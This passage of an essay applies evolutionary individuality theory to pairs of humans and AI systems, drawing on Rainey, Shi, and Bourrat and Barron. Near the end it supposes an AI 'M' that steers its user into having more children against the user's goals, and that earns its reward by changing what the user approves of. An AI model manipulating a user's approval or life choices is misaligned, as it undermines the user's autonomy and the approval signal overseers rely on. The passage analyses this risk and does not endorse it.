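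Rainey's later paper compares three arrangements. In the first, AI systems remain central services that influence human evolution without reproducing. In the second, they form lineages of their own and enter partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit them, as in the 2023 scheme. Only the last two could produce a new individual, and Rainey places today's large language models in the first. He also describes a company that stores its routines and knowledge in an AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff, producing a daughter company that resembles the original.

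Rainey warns that people might end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate. Selection on the pair would not depend on which partner had created the other.

One objection is that people have long shaped and depended on tools, yet a carpenter and a hammer aren't becoming one organism. Rainey replies that a hammer can't learn from its user and respond in real time, so the two can't adapt to each other nearly as fast as a person and an AI can. This explains why AI might integrate with people more quickly, but inheritance is the harder condition to meet. When a company updates a model for all its users at once, a child's AI resembles everybody else's as much as the parents'. The company can also replace the model many times before the child grows up, so selection has few inherited differences between families to act on.

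A law could require families to keep separate copies, but whoever enforced it would have a lot of power. Rainey worries that a state or a religious group could insert algorithms that steer people towards its own ends. The scaffolding would then serve a third party whose goals might govern both P and M.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that even a successful transition might not create a single mind. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to jointly maintaining memories that both partners can use and revise, and does not consider the highest level established. A pair could also reach that level without becoming a unit of selection.

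### Fitness is not a goal

An organism's goals need not increase its fitness. Someone who uses contraception has goals that reduce their fitness, and a mule can pursue food even though it is almost always sterile. Biologists often summarise what selection tends to produce by describing organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Bourrat and Barron warn against mistaking such "as if" descriptions for real goals.

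The difference would matter a lot under Rainey's scheme. Suppose one version of M gives P the 4-hour days it wants, and P has one child. Another version makes P miserable but steers it into having three. If each child receives a copy of its parent's version, the second version leaves three times as many copies as the first after one generation and nine times as many after two. P and the second version of M would together be a better evolutionary individual, but the pair would serve P's goals worse.

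Today's hybrids don't face this pressure, because a person and a device needn't reproduce together. They also lack the shared fate that aligned the nucleus with the mitochondrion. If P has no children, M's developer can still copy M to a million other users.

A developer could try to give M and P a shared interest by rewarding M only when P approves of its work. But approval is easier to manipulate than reproduction. A false signal that a mitochondrion has divided doesn't produce another mitochondrion, but M could earn its reward by changing what P approves of.
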